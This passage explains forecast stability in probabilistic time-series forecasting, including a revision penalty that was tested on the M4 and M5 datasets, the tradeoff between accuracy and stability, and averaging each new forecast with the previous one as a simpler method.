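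Real forecasts also change because of noise. A model refitted at each origin gets slightly different parameters, and a flexible model may react to a small change in its inputs. Smoothing removes some of this noise, so it can make forecasts more accurate. Van Belle and colleagues cite work by Godahewa and others, who averaged new forecasts with earlier ones and found that a small weight on the earlier forecast could improve both stability and accuracy. In an earlier study, Van Belle and others trained a neural network with a penalty for forecast revisions and found that this could also improve both for point forecasts.

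The 2026 study extends that penalty to probabilistic forecasts of any shape. The network predicts every quantile of the outcome at once, and the penalty is the average distance between matching quantiles of successive forecasts for the same date. Van Belle and colleagues tested it on 48,000 monthly M4 series, forecasting up to six months ahead from 13 origins, and on daily sales of 3,049 M5 products, forecasting up to 14 days ahead from 15 origins. They measured forecast error with the continuous ranked probability score, which extends absolute error to probabilistic forecasts.

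| Increase in forecast error | Cut in instability, M4 monthly | Cut in instability, M5 products |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26.1% | 60.4% |
| 1% | 29.9% | 65.0% |
| 2.5% | 44.5% | 78.3% |
| 5% | 56.6% | 86.0% |
| 10% | 68.9% | 91.5% |

Giving up the first half a percent of accuracy makes the forecasts much more stable, and each further loss of accuracy adds less stability. Instability falls more for the M5 products, probably because daily sales are noisy and much of each revision is a reaction to noise. Van Belle and colleagues interpolated these figures between trained models and trained each model only once, so small differences in the table are uncertain.

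Averaging each new forecast with the previous one needs no retraining, and it did nearly as well as the trained penalty when the smoothing was light. With a weight of one quarter on the previous smoothed forecast, instability on M5 fell by 26.4 percent and error rose by 0.1 percent. On M4, instability fell by 22.1 percent and error rose by 0.8 percent, slightly worse than with the trained penalty. A company that wants more stable forecasts can start with averaging, since it works with any model and even with forecasts that staff have adjusted by hand.

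A bad forecast can easily be stable, so stability should never be the only criterion. On the M4 data, the seasonal naive forecast was 98 percent more stable than the unpenalized network, but its error was more than twice as large. Ma and colleagues see stability mainly as a way to choose between forecasts of similar accuracy. They also point out that their score penalizes a justified revision, such as raising a forecast of winter coat sales when the weather turns cold, as heavily as a pointless one.

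Once the actual value is known, a tester can separate the two kinds of revision by checking whether each one moved the forecast closer to it. In the nine-value example, the forecast for time 7 went from 20 to 21 to 23, and the actual value was 22. The change to 21 halved the error, and the change to 23 reversed the error's sign without changing its size.
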